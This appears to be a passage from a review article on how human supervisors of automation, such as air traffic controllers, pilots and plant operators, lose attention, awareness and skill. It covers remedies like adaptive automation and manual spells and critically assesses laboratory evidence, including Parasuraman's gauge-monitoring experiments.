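# Keeping human supervisors of automation engaged: adaptive automation, function allocation and related designs

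## How supervisors of automation lose touch, and the designs meant to prevent it

Supervisory control is work in which a machine performs a task and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight. Power station operators do too, as do drivers who remain responsible while their cars steer and brake by themselves. The person must notice when the machine goes wrong and then take over its task. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have warned since the early 1980s that reliable automation makes people worse at both because it gives them so little to do. Designers have proposed several remedies, including adaptive automation, in which the system moves tasks between person and machine during operation. Researchers have studied adaptive automation for decades, but working systems rarely include it.

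### An hour and a year at the radar screen

At the Maastricht air traffic control centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, computers already help controllers detect conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a planned successor that would propose the best resolution and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry it out alone.

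That controller does not exist yet. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) places current European operations at the lowest level of the official automation scale, where computers gather and analyse information and the controller makes every decision. In the United States, transportation secretary Sean Duffy said in September 2026 that AI would at first only give controllers information (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*).

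Suppose, though, that a controller works a night shift with the finished system, watching the computer resolve one conflict after another. Within the hour, the controller's attention drifts. Drawing on earlier laboratory work, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

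Supervisors can also lose awareness without noticing. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, had controllers from several US centres work 30-minute simulations, sometimes directing the traffic and sometimes only monitoring it. Monitoring felt like lighter work, but the controllers took longer to answer questions about the traffic and recalled fewer aircraft positions afterwards. Heavier traffic slowed their answers sharply when they were monitoring, but not when they were in control. Yet they rated their awareness as no worse when monitoring. That last result is the worrying one, because people who do not realise they have lost awareness have no reason to try to regain it.

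Over a year, a controller who almost never separates two aircraft by hand would get out of practice. *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control* reports a growing fear in the profession that smarter automation will erode controllers' skills, as it reportedly has those of airline pilots. The COVID-19 pandemic hints at how this might happen, because light traffic also left controllers short of practice. According to de Rooij, controllers reported that their skills had eroded, and they needed extra simulator time to stay proficient in heavy traffic.

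### Three separate losses

The controller in this example has lost three things, and people who write about automation often run them together.

Supervisors of automation can lose attention, situation awareness and manual skill. Loss of attention is often called complacency, which means checking the automation less often than its actual reliability warrants and so missing failures. Complacency is a matter of degree, and someone who rarely checks a machine that almost never fails may be behaving sensibly. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what will happen next. Manual skill is the ability to do the task oneself. A supervisor is "out of the loop" after losing awareness, practice or both because the machine does the work.

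A supervisor can suffer one of these losses without the others. A veteran in the first week of a new system may already be complacent but still have all the old skill, while a trainee may watch every aircraft closely without knowing how to separate them. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, lists complacency, unfamiliarity from being out of the loop, and skill loss as distinct problems of highly automated systems.

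This matters for design because a remedy may reduce one loss but not the others. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, asked eight people to watch a fully automated, simplified version of air traffic control. At regular intervals, a window beside the radar screen showed them a yes-or-no question about the traffic. When the automation failed, workload rose less for people who had been answering the more demanding questions, but their safety and the efficiency of their manual control did not clearly improve. With eight participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit to safety or control, but it does show why a gain on one measure is weak grounds for expecting a gain on another.

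### Bainbridge's irony

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical plants. She started with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The designer still leaves the operator the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, and usually adds two more: watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over calls for more skill than usual, because something is already wrong with the process. The irony is that the operator has had months of automation with no chance to practise that skill.

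In her account, an experienced operator who wants to move a plant to a new output level makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the output goes smoothly to its target. An inexperienced operator overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. Because this skill at timing fades without use, a former expert who has only been monitoring may now be inexperienced. Such an operator has to wait to see what each action does and, when a reading looks odd, has trouble telling whether the plant has a fault or the last correction was clumsy.

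Not knowing the current state of the process makes this worse. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must take over in seconds has no time for this. The automation may also have been compensating for a developing fault, which keeps the readings normal until the fault is beyond control.

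She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

The paper's argument draws on industrial experience and other people's studies, with no experiment of its own, but it has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that rely heavily on technology, found that the ironies remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable. Later researchers recast part of the problem as a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance when the automation fails.

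### Five families of remedy

Function allocation means deciding which tasks a person does and which a machine does. In fixed automation, that division stays the same throughout operation. The first family of remedies, task reallocation, lets it change.

In adaptable automation, the operator changes how much the machine does, as when a driver switches cruise control on for the motorway and off in town. In adaptive automation, the system makes the change. O'Hara and Higgins define adaptive automation as a real-time change in the degree of automation, which is how much of the task the machine does, counting both its authority and how far it goes from gathering information to acting. The condition that sets off the change is called the trigger. In air traffic control, an adaptive system might take over routine flights when the controller's workload climbs and return them when it drops. Returning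 flights is meant to support attention and situation awareness by giving an idle supervisor something to do. Taking them over addresses overload, which is a different problem. Manual skill might also benefit if the returned work is frequent and difficult enough to count as practice.

In shared control, the person and the machine act on the same control at the same time instead of taking turns. For example, a lane-keeping system nudges a steering wheel that the driver is also holding. The driver can feel what the machine is doing and has to stay physically involved, which is meant to preserve both attention and awareness. Preserving skill is at most a secondary benefit, and depends on how much the driver still steers.

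The direct remedy for skill loss is periodic manual operation, in which people do by hand a task the machine could do, as when a pilot switches off the autopilot on a quiet approach. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that suggestion was "laughable". In a 2013 safety alert quoted by O'Hara and Higgins, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually when workload is low. There is no obvious reason why a short period of manual control should also keep operators alert for the rest of a shift.

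Graded alarms have more than two states and direct the supervisor's attention by signaling when to look and how urgently. A likelihood alarm shows how probable it is that the danger is real, much as a weather service issues a watch when a storm is possible and a warning when one is imminent. A staged alarm grows stronger as a danger nears or a warning goes unanswered, like a parking sensor that beeps faster as the bumper approaches a wall. Graded alarms are meant partly to reduce alarm fatigue, the slower or missing responses that follow many false or unimportant alarms. O'Hara and Higgins describe nuclear operators facing a flood of alarms after a plant disturbance. The risk is that supervisors may become complacent about the alarms themselves. Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system stopped working, and expected that an operator would not after a long period without trouble.

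The last family, attention checks, requires supervisors to show that they are paying attention. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) used owners' videos to reconstruct how Tesla's system responded in about 2017 when it detected no hands on the wheel. After a first message, the border of the instrument display began to pulse at 2 seconds, and beeps followed at 15 and 25 seconds. At 30 seconds the car turned off automatic steering for the rest of the drive and began to slow, and at 37 seconds its hazard lights came on. This design combines an attention check with a staged alarm. Cadillac's system used a camera facing the driver instead of checking for hands on the wheel.

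Attention checks do not build or maintain skill, and they can test attention only through some outward sign of it. A driver can keep a hand on the wheel while thinking about something else. An older check required operators to keep a written log of plant readings, but Bainbridge had already noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The questions that Kim and colleagues used are more demanding, since answering them correctly takes some knowledge of the traffic.

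Another option is not to ask people to supervise at all. Cabrall and colleagues put this first among six groups of solutions, but fewer than about 5% of the studies in their survey took it up.

### How researchers measure the losses

The most direct measure of complacency is the share of automation failures that supervisors detect when an experimenter deliberately makes the automation fail. A miss does not prove complacency, because a person can look straight at a failure and not recognise it, so some researchers also track eye movements. Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does the task after the automation fails or hands it back. This outcome matters most in practice, but it depends on both awareness and skill, and a poor result does not show which was lacking.

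Researchers measure awareness separately by asking questions about the situation and scoring the accuracy or speed of the answers. They measure workload by asking people to rate how busy they feel. A low rating is not necessarily good, since a supervisor with nothing to do will also give one.

Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, used several of these measures on eight retired US controllers in 60-minute simulations. In one condition, the controllers detected and resolved conflicts themselves. In the other, the computer detected the conflicts, and the screen showed no traffic until the computer had found one. Every three minutes, the controllers rated their workload from 1 to 6 and then answered a yes-or-no question about the traffic.

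| Measure | Controller detects conflicts | Computer detects conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Average workload rating, normal traffic | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average workload rating, traffic 20% heavier | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Questions answered correctly, normal traffic | 78% | 75% |
| Questions answered correctly, traffic 20% heavier | 74% | 70% |
| Average time to a correct answer | 6.1 seconds | 7.1 seconds |
| Average time to resolve a conflict once detected | 68 seconds | 45 seconds |

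Workload and answering time differed by a statistically significant amount. Accuracy did not, and the difference in resolution time fell just short of significance. The study would therefore have found no loss of awareness if it had measured only accuracy, and a small loss if it had measured only answering time. Mercer and colleagues doubted that a gap of about a second means much.

### What each kind of evidence can show

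Laboratory experiments are the best way to establish cause, because the experimenter can give two groups the same task and change only the automation. But the experiments are less realistic than actual operations. Participants are often novices who learn a simplified task in an afternoon, and the automation has to fail far more often than a real system would to produce enough failures to study. People who have just seen a failure may well watch more carefully than people who have not seen one in five years.

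Simulator studies with professionals combine realistic work with real expertise, which novices cannot imitate. But the sessions are short, and the participants know that someone is watching. Willems and Truitt thought their experiment was too brief to change well-rehearsed eye-movement habits. A simulator's design can also affect how participants work. In the NASA simulation that Mercer and colleagues ran, the screen went blank again once a conflict was resolved, even if the controller had turned an aircraft off course and still needed to turn it back. This may have led controllers to choose cruder instructions, such as a change of altitude, which were quicker to give.

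Only studies that follow people over months or years can show how skill fades at its natural pace, but these studies seldom assign people to conditions at random. If pilots who often fly by hand are better at it, the practice may have made them better, or the better pilots may have chosen to practise.

Field observation shows how people use a system when no experimenter has set the rules. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. A laboratory study would probably not have revealed this. But observers can't control events, usually have no comparison group, and may wait years to see a serious failure.

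Accident reports cover those failures in detail. In 2009 the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 failed over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew took over manually and lost control; 228 people died. O'Hara and Higgins quote the investigators' conclusion that the pilots were completely surprised and probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings. The investigation found failures of awareness and also raised concerns about manual flying skill. An accident like this shows that the danger is real but not how common it is, because crews who recover from the same fault do not get a report of that kind. It also doesn't show whether better awareness or better handling alone would have saved the aircraft.

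## The theoretical case for varying who does the work

Adaptive automation began as a reaction against an older method, in which designers divided tasks between people and machines once, before anyone used the system.

### Fitts's list and its critics

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control* (Inagaki, 2003) reprints the list. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large memory, reasoning inductively and using judgement. Machines were better at reacting fast and applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Machines have improved a good deal since then.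 The list does not include watching a machine for hours in case it fails among the things people do better.

The list suggests giving each function to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. Inagaki contrasts this with two methods that take less account of people. In "leftover" allocation, the designer automates everything possible and leaves the rest to people, as Bainbridge's designer did. In "economic" allocation, the designer automates a function only if a machine is cheaper than an operator. Neither method ensures that the resulting job will make sense to the person doing it.

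Critics found the list hard to use. Inagaki reports that Price (1985) and Sharit (1997) objected that it was too general and contained no quantities. Sheridan (2002) pointed out that a designer would need data on how well people and machines perform in the particular setting, and that such data mostly do not exist. Drawing on Jordan's 1963 argument, Sheridan proposed to stop comparing people with machines but to keep the facts about what each does well, since the two complement each other.

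Inagaki also objects that a person who is better than the machine at the start of a shift may be worse after several tiring hours, or when a decision has to be made in seconds. The designer therefore has to ask who should do the task and when.

### The substitution myth

A more basic objection is that the list treats a job as a set of separate parts, as if a designer could hand one part to a machine and leave the others unchanged. Critics call this assumption the substitution myth. In 2002, Dekker and Woods criticized Fitts-style lists, arguing that automation changes the nature of people's work and forces them to adapt.

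By scanning the screen for conflicts, an air traffic controller also builds up a picture of the traffic. If a computer takes over the scanning, the controller loses that source of knowledge and must also check the computer's work.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared partial and full automation of a targeting task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, while the pilot kept the decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, which left them with less to do by taking over the release decision as well.

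The same objection applies to adaptive automation. When the computer returns some flights to a controller, the controller's job is different from what it was before automation. The controller must now also keep track of which flights the computer still has, and may not know why the computer turned an aircraft ten minutes ago.

### Rouse's proposal

The engineer William Rouse traced the idea of changing the allocation during operation to a 1974 University of Illinois project, sponsored by the US Air Force, on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. By Rouse's account, which Inagaki quotes, the team at first cared mainly about getting the technology to work. Then they found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose actions that were each reasonable but conflicted. Trying to prevent these conflicts led the team to function allocation and to lists like Fitts's, which they found frustrating.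 Either the pilot or the computer could do many of the tasks acceptably, so the team questioned why each task should be permanently assigned to one of them. Rouse published on the idea in 1976 and 1977. In Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, Raja Parasuraman identifies an earlier precursor in the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider's work in 1960.

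Airline pilots already vary how they divide work with the automation during a flight. In Inagaki's example, they usually control both the aircraft's course and its vertical path during take-off, may hand the vertical path to the automation in the climb, and often hand over both in the cruise. During the descent they may take one back. A designer choosing one permanent allocation would have four options, from automating neither function to automating both, and none would be practical.

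A change in who does the work counts as adaptive only if its trigger was chosen for a purpose such as improving safety or evening out the workload. Inagaki describes a change that doesn't qualify. A crew is preparing for an automatic landing when a strong wind forces a change of runway. The new runway lacks the equipment for automatic landings, so the pilots have to fly the approach themselves, over mountains and short of time. Control has passed from machine to person, but nobody arranged this for either purpose.

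Rouse's team had been trying to stop pilot and computer from working against each other. By the early 1990s researchers were also discussing adaptive automation as a remedy for the harm that automation does to its supervisors. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, wrote that it might limit the drawbacks of automation and keep its benefits.

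### Routine performance against performance after failure

That hope matters most if no fixed allocation can deliver both. Testing whether any can requires a way to rank systems by degree of automation. Researchers commonly divide a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and ask how much authority the machine has at each. The collision-avoidance system in an airliner, for example, detects another aircraft, predicts a collision and tells the pilots to climb, but the pilots fly the climb. A version that flew the manoeuvre itself would have a higher degree of automation.

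Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, treating conditions as tied if their results did not differ significantly. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones, to measure how well the two rankings agreed, then averaged it across experiments.

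| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

As automation increased, people did better at routine work but worse after a failure. Christopher Wickens, one of the four, calls this the lumberjack effect, because a higher tree falls harder (*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, 2021). The results for awareness and workload were weaker and more mixed. In two of the 12 experiments that measured workload, people reported more workload as automation increased, which critics of the substitution myth would expect to happen sometimes.

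The pattern looked much stronger in the six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps choose an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves remember the situation better, an instance of what psychologists call the generation effect. The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured return-to-manual performance, judging by the correlations listed for each.

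Some researchers had recommended a medium degree of automation as the best compromise. Onnasch and colleagues doubted this, because each step up seemed to bring some added risk after a failure. If they are right, a fixed system gives up something at every setting. A system that changes its setting might do better by running at a high degree most of the time and dropping to a lower one often enough to keep the supervisor ready.

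It is less clear how far to rely on the trade-off. The correlations show how consistently the results pointed one way, but not how much worse people did after a failure. Most of the participants were students. Wickens himself, writing in Hancock and colleagues, warned that the trade-off was far from inevitable. In work he and others reported in 2010, more automation improved routine performance without necessarily harming the response to failure. He thought that clear displays, or training people to expect the unexpected, might prevent the harm. If so, a designer could get much of what adaptive automation promises while keeping the allocation fixed. Jamieson and Skraaning reported that professional nuclear operators did not show the expected trade-off, and they doubt that anyone can predict performance in complex plants from experiments like these.

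### Four premises

Even if the trade-off is real, the argument that switching will help depends on four further claims: that supervisors disengage more the longer the automation runs, that a spell of manual work restores their attention, that the benefit lasts after the automation resumes, and that the gains from switching outweigh its drawbacks.

*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) provides direct evidence that monitoring gets worse over time. In 30-minute sessions with one automation failure, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. This happened both when people did three flight tasks at once and when they did only a simple visual watching task, so long watching may be enough to cause the decline, even without automation. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*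 (2010), complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Giving a task back to a supervisor who already has competing tasks adds to that competition.

The psychologist Neville Moray raised a different objection to the first premise. If it is sensible to check a reliable machine only rarely, a missed failure is just a consequence of a good policy. Judging whether people look too rarely therefore requires a standard for how often they should look. *A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* supplies one for a flight simulation with several tasks. The best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, but people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable followed a pattern that incurred larger penalties in the model. This counts against Moray's reading of that experiment, as long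 as the model's penalties reflect what mattered to the participants. It does not settle whether people check too rarely when a real system fails once in several years.

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) supports the second premise with an experiment in which temporarily giving an automated task back to people improved their monitoring of the automation. The reason is unclear. Doing the task may have renewed their grasp of it, or any interruption might have helped by breaking the monotony or reminding people that the machine was not always in control. If any interruption would have helped, a rest or a prompt might work as well and be easier to provide. It's also uncertain how far the benefit extends, since an hour of steering aircraft by hand may do little for a controller's attention to some other automated function.

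The value of the benefit then depends on how long it lasts. If attention falls back as soon as the machine resumes, the supervisor is better prepared only during the manual spell, when there is the least automation to supervise. Whatever wore attention down the first time may start again at once. More frequent manual spells would counter this, but they would also mean more handovers and more time at the less efficient setting.

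Handovers are the difficulty with the fourth premise. The person taking over a task has to stop doing something else, work out the task's current state and remember from then on who is responsible for it. Experiments have measured some disruption after a switch. The supervisors who most need to be brought back into the task are also the least prepared to take it over. Glenn Wilson, another contributor to Hancock and colleagues, notes that help arriving at the wrong moment can also interfere with the operator and add to the mental load.

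### A network that learns not to respond

The first three premises would be easier to believe if a single mechanism explained them, and Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) proposed one in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. A connectionist model is a computer simulation built from simple, linked units. With experience, the links that produce correct responses grow stronger and those that produce wrong ones grow weaker.

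When a gauge drifts out of range under manual control, the operator's correct response is to adjust it, and each adjustment strengthens the link between seeing the drift and acting. Under automation, the machine makes the adjustment, so the operator's correct response is to do nothing. The operator is still learning, though, and the link weakens each time the machine corrects a drift. When the automation fails, the gauge looks the same as it did before, but it no longer prompts the operator to act.

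Returning control to the supervisor reverses the process, because action is once again the correct response and each adjustment rebuilds the link. When the automation resumes, the link weakens only gradually, as occasions for doing nothing accumulate. On this account, the benefit of a period of manual control should continue after it ends, but not indefinitely.

In the model, practice at not responding is enough to cause the problem, even if operators are not lazy and do not trust the machine too much. The model also suggests a way to test the two explanations of why spells of manual work help. If weakened links are the whole problem, a rest should help much less than a spell of manual work, because a rest gives no practice at responding.

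Farrell and Lewandowsky showed that their model could reproduce four known findings: the basic complacency effect, the effect of whether the automation's reliability varies, the effect of task complexity, and the recovery after control returns to the operator. The model is therefore a coherent explanation of existing results, but this is weaker support than predicting new ones. It also explains only whether people respond to a signal, while understanding the traffic and keeping aircraft separated involve much more than that.

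### What switching has to achieve

A small calculation shows how the premises fit together. All the numbers in it are invented.

Let p be the chance that the automation fails during an hour of work. An hour without a failure carries a routine loss R, from delays and small inefficiencies. An hour with a failure carries a loss F. The expected loss per hour is then

(1 − p)R + pF.

Suppose that high automation has R = 1 and F = 100, while an intermediate degree has R = 2 and F = 30. High automation is the more efficient of the two on an ordinary day and much worse on a bad one. They break even when

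(1 − p) + 100p = 2(1 − p) + 30p,

which gives p = 1/71, or about 1.4%. If failures are rarer than that, permanent high automation is the better of the two fixed choices.

Now let p be 1%. High automation has an expected loss of 0.99 + 1.00 = 1.99, and intermediate automation 1.98 + 0.30 = 2.28. Suppose that the system spends a fifth of its time at the intermediate degree, and that this practice keeps the supervisor sharp enough to cut F under high automation from 100 to 60. The expected loss during the high-automation hours falls to 0.99 + 0.60 = 1.59. The average over all hours is

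0.8 × 1.59 + 0.2 × 2.28 = 1.728,

or about 1.73. Switching saves about 0.26 per hour, so a switching cost above that cancels the gain.

The table also includes two other failure rates and a version of switching in which the benefit ends when the manual period ends, so F under high automation stays at 100. None of the figures accounts for any harm from switching itself.

| Arrangement | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 2% |
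|---|---|---|---|
| Always high automation | 1.10 | 1.99 | 2.98 |
| Always intermediate automation | 2.03 | 2.28 | 2.56 |
| Switching, benefit lasts | 1.25 | 1.73 | 2.26 |
| Switching, benefit does not last | 1.28 | 2.05 | 2.90 |

Without a lasting benefit, switching only mixes the two fixed settings, and one of them always does at least as well as the mixture. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, but the lasting benefit does not have to be large. At p = 1%, cutting F from 100 to just under 93 would be enough if switching itself caused no losses.

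The failure rate makes a bigger difference. With these numbers, switching performs worse than permanent high automation whenever p is below about 0.43%, even if the benefit lasts and the handovers cause no loss. The intermediate hours reduce routine performance every day, and failures are too rare for the benefit to make up for it. A designer could still justify switching for a very reliable system if a failure would be catastrophic, or if the intermediate setting reduced routine performance very little. But reliability on its own weakens the case for switching, even though Bainbridge expected operators to be least prepared when automation is very reliable.

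## Laboratory experiments that hand a task back to the operator

The case for switching depends on whether a period of manual work still helps after the machine resumes the task. Raja Parasuraman's laboratory at the Catholic University of America tested this most directly. It first showed that people are bad at monitoring a machine that behaves consistently, then tried giving them the task back for ten minutes.

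### Missed failures at four gauges

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and ran pumps to hold the fuel in the main tanks at a set level. The computer did a third task, checking the engine gauges for malfunctions, and participants had to catch any that it missed.

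*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an earlier stage of the work, with 24 participants. Each of four gauges had a pointer that wobbled around the middle of its scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one of the pointers shifted off centre. Usually the computer detected the shift, showed a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a shift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

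For some participants the computer always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions, and for others it always caught 9. For the rest, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

After the first 40 minutes, people with the alternating computer were catching more than 80% of its failures. People with a consistent computer caught far fewer, and whether their computer missed two malfunctions in ten minutes or seven made no significant difference. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters shut off the automation. The people who were used to a consistent computer then improved but did not catch up with the others.

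This result bears on the argument that people may miss failures simply because they sensibly check reliable machines less. Someone following that policy would check a computer that misses seven of 16 malfunctions more often than one that misses two. These participants showed no sign of doing so, although the groups were small enough that a modest difference could have gone undetected.

In the published experiment with 40 people, the disadvantage of consistent automation appeared after about 20 minutes, and only when participants also had tasks other than watching the gauges. Molloy and Parasuraman later found that monitoring declined even without competing tasks, but their participants had a single failure to catch in half an hour, while those in the earlier experiment had one every few minutes.

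### Ten minutes of manual monitoring

In 1996, Parasuraman and colleagues reported a possible remedy, using the same three tasks over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges from the computer for ten minutes. Members of a second group did so only if their own monitoring had fallen short of a set standard, and a control group never did. All three groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. Afterwards, with the computer back in charge of the gauges, the first two groups caught significantly more.

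*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects early papers from a US Navy research programme. Two of them, from Parasuraman's laboratory, appear to describe the same experiment, although they differ on whether it had three sessions or four. Eighteen non-pilots took part, so each of the three groups probably had about six people. The standard was 57% of failures detected. The table combines the results from these two papers with the laboratory's earlier measurements of pilots and non-pilots.

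| Participants | Situation | Malfunctions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Non-pilots, earlier experiment | Watching the gauges themselves | over 75% |
| Non-pilots, earlier experiment | Backing up the computer | about 32% |
| Pilots, earlier experiment | Watching the gauges themselves | about 70% |
| Pilots, earlier experiment | Backing up the computer | about 55% |
| All three groups | Backing up the computer, first 40 minutes | about 35% |
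| Groups eligible for manual work | First 10 minutes after the manual period | about 60% |
| Controls | The same 10 minutes | about 30% |

Ten minutes of manual work roughly doubled failure detection compared with the controls, to 60%, in the first ten minutes after the computer resumed. The advantage shrank over the rest of the experiment, which followed people for about 40 minutes at most if it had three sessions.

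O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at approximately 66%. This must be a relative gain, because adding 66 percentage points to 35% would exceed 100%. Raising 35% by 66% gives about 58%, close to the figure in the table.

The group with the performance standard did about as well as the group that took over at a fixed time. This is weak evidence on whether tailoring the timing to the individual helps. The average before the manual period was far below the 57% standard, so most people in the first group probably took over the gauges at the same time as the fixed-time group.

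The laboratory repeated the fixed-time version with experienced pilots. Pilots who took over the gauges detected significantly more failures afterwards than pilots who did not, although the two groups had started at the same level. The pilots were better overall at detecting failures than the non-pilots, so taking over the gauges had less room to improve their performance.

### What the ten minutes changed

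Rest is an unlikely explanation, because people had to do three tasks by hand instead of two during the ten-minute manual period. The division into sessions suggests that they also had breaks between sessions. If so, the breaks did little for the control participants.

The manual period may have helped by teaching people what a failure looks like, but two findings count against this explanation. If the gauges followed the 1992 schedule, each person faced 16 malfunctions in ten minutes and saw the pointer return to the centre after every correct response, which was intensive practice at the skill the experimenters later scored. In the earlier experiments, though, people could already spot most malfunctions when they did the task by hand. Most of the benefit of the manual period also seems to have been temporary, and people should not have forgotten within the hour what a shifted pointer looked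 like.

More plausibly, the manual period changed what people expected. After handling every malfunction for ten minutes, they may have looked at the gauges more often, and then less often as the computer handled most malfunctions by itself. This would explain why the gain faded, but it fits less well with the 1992 finding that people did no better with a computer that missed seven malfunctions than with one that missed two.

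The manual period may also have changed people's priorities. In the 1992 experiment, the experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and fuel because the computer would handle the gauges. If people in the later experiment had the same instructions, they would have understood from taking over the gauges that the gauges were now their job. They could have kept giving the gauges some of that priority after the computer resumed.

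Novelty is the hardest explanation to rule out. The control group did the same job throughout, while the others had a change of routine and a warning before the computer resumed monitoring the gauges. To isolate the effect of manual monitoring, the experiment needed another group that spent the ten minutes on an unrelated task or simply received a message that the computer was missing malfunctions.

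Novelty may explain why monitoring improves after a manual period. The people with the alternating computer caught over 80% of failures without ever taking the gauges back, so people can monitor well without a manual period if the machine's behaviour keeps changing. No designer would make a machine less reliable just to get this benefit, but the result means that better monitoring after a manual period is not, by itself, evidence that manual practice caused the improvement. The connectionist explanation, in which practice at responding rebuilds a weakened link, remains one candidate among several.

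### Repeating the manual period

If the gain fades, the obvious answer is to hand the task back again. In one of the papers that Morrison collected, the laboratory tried this with a group that took over the gauges twice. Detection was significantly better after the manual periods than before them. The paper concluded that a designer could sustain the benefit by choosing how often to return the task, based on how well the operator needs to monitor.

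Two returns are not much evidence for that conclusion. If novelty explains part of the gain, that part might wear off by the tenth return, and an experiment that stopped at the second would not show it.

The schedule also required a lot of manual work. People did the task by hand for ten minutes of each 30-minute cycle. That may be acceptable for watching four gauges, but less so where the machine is faster or more accurate than the person.

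Another experiment in the series let some people refuse the manual period. The laboratory had not finished analysing the data, but early results showed the improvement lasting for several ten-minute blocks.

Twenty years later, a larger experiment failed to find the effect. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, randomly assigned 60 people to five groups. Four groups took over the gauges midway through the experiment, using either the original simulation software or a newer version, on either an old cathode-ray monitor or a flat screen. The fifth used the original software on the old monitor and never took over. The manual period did not significantly affect how well people detected failures. Mustapha Mouloua worked on both this study and the 1996 one, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the result.

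The failure to replicate is not decisive. Only one of the four groups matched the controls in everything except the manual period, and if the groups were equal in size, that comparison had 12 people on each side and could have missed a modest benefit. But the original experiment reported that detection doubled, with even fewer people, and an effect that large should have been easier to find. Stader and colleagues also found that monitoring differed significantly between the two versions of the software, though the task was much the same in both. The benefit of a manual period may likewise depend on display details that have little to do with the theory.

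### How few direct tests there are

O'Hara and Higgins wrote in 2020 that the 1996 experiment was the only one they had found that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with automation failures. Stader and colleagues had also tested this, as had the laboratory in its experiments with pilots and with repeated returns. All of these studies used the same family of simulation software, and Parasuraman or Mouloua was involved in each. Together, their results are less favourable than those of the 1996 paper alone.

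The shortage is surprising given the number of experiments on adaptive automation. Most measure how well people perform while the automation is working. Some also compare adaptive automation only with no automation, so any improvement may come simply from having automation. A test of the remedy has to compare adaptive automation with fixed automation and then make the automation fail.

In an experiment by Shaw and colleagues (2010), summarised by O'Hara and Higgins, students controlled three simulated drones and could choose how much of the work to automate, an arrangement known as adaptable automation. They tracked more targets when they had more settings to choose from, but when something happened that the automation could not handle, they dealt with it no faster than people working entirely by hand. The experiment had no fixed-automation group, so it cannot show whether they would have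 done worse without being able to switch.

The gauge experiments measured only whether people noticed failures. Pressing a key when a pointer shifts takes no diagnosis and almost no skill, so the results do not show whether an air traffic controller who noticed a conflict that the automation had missed would resolve it safely.

### Changing the automation on a timetable

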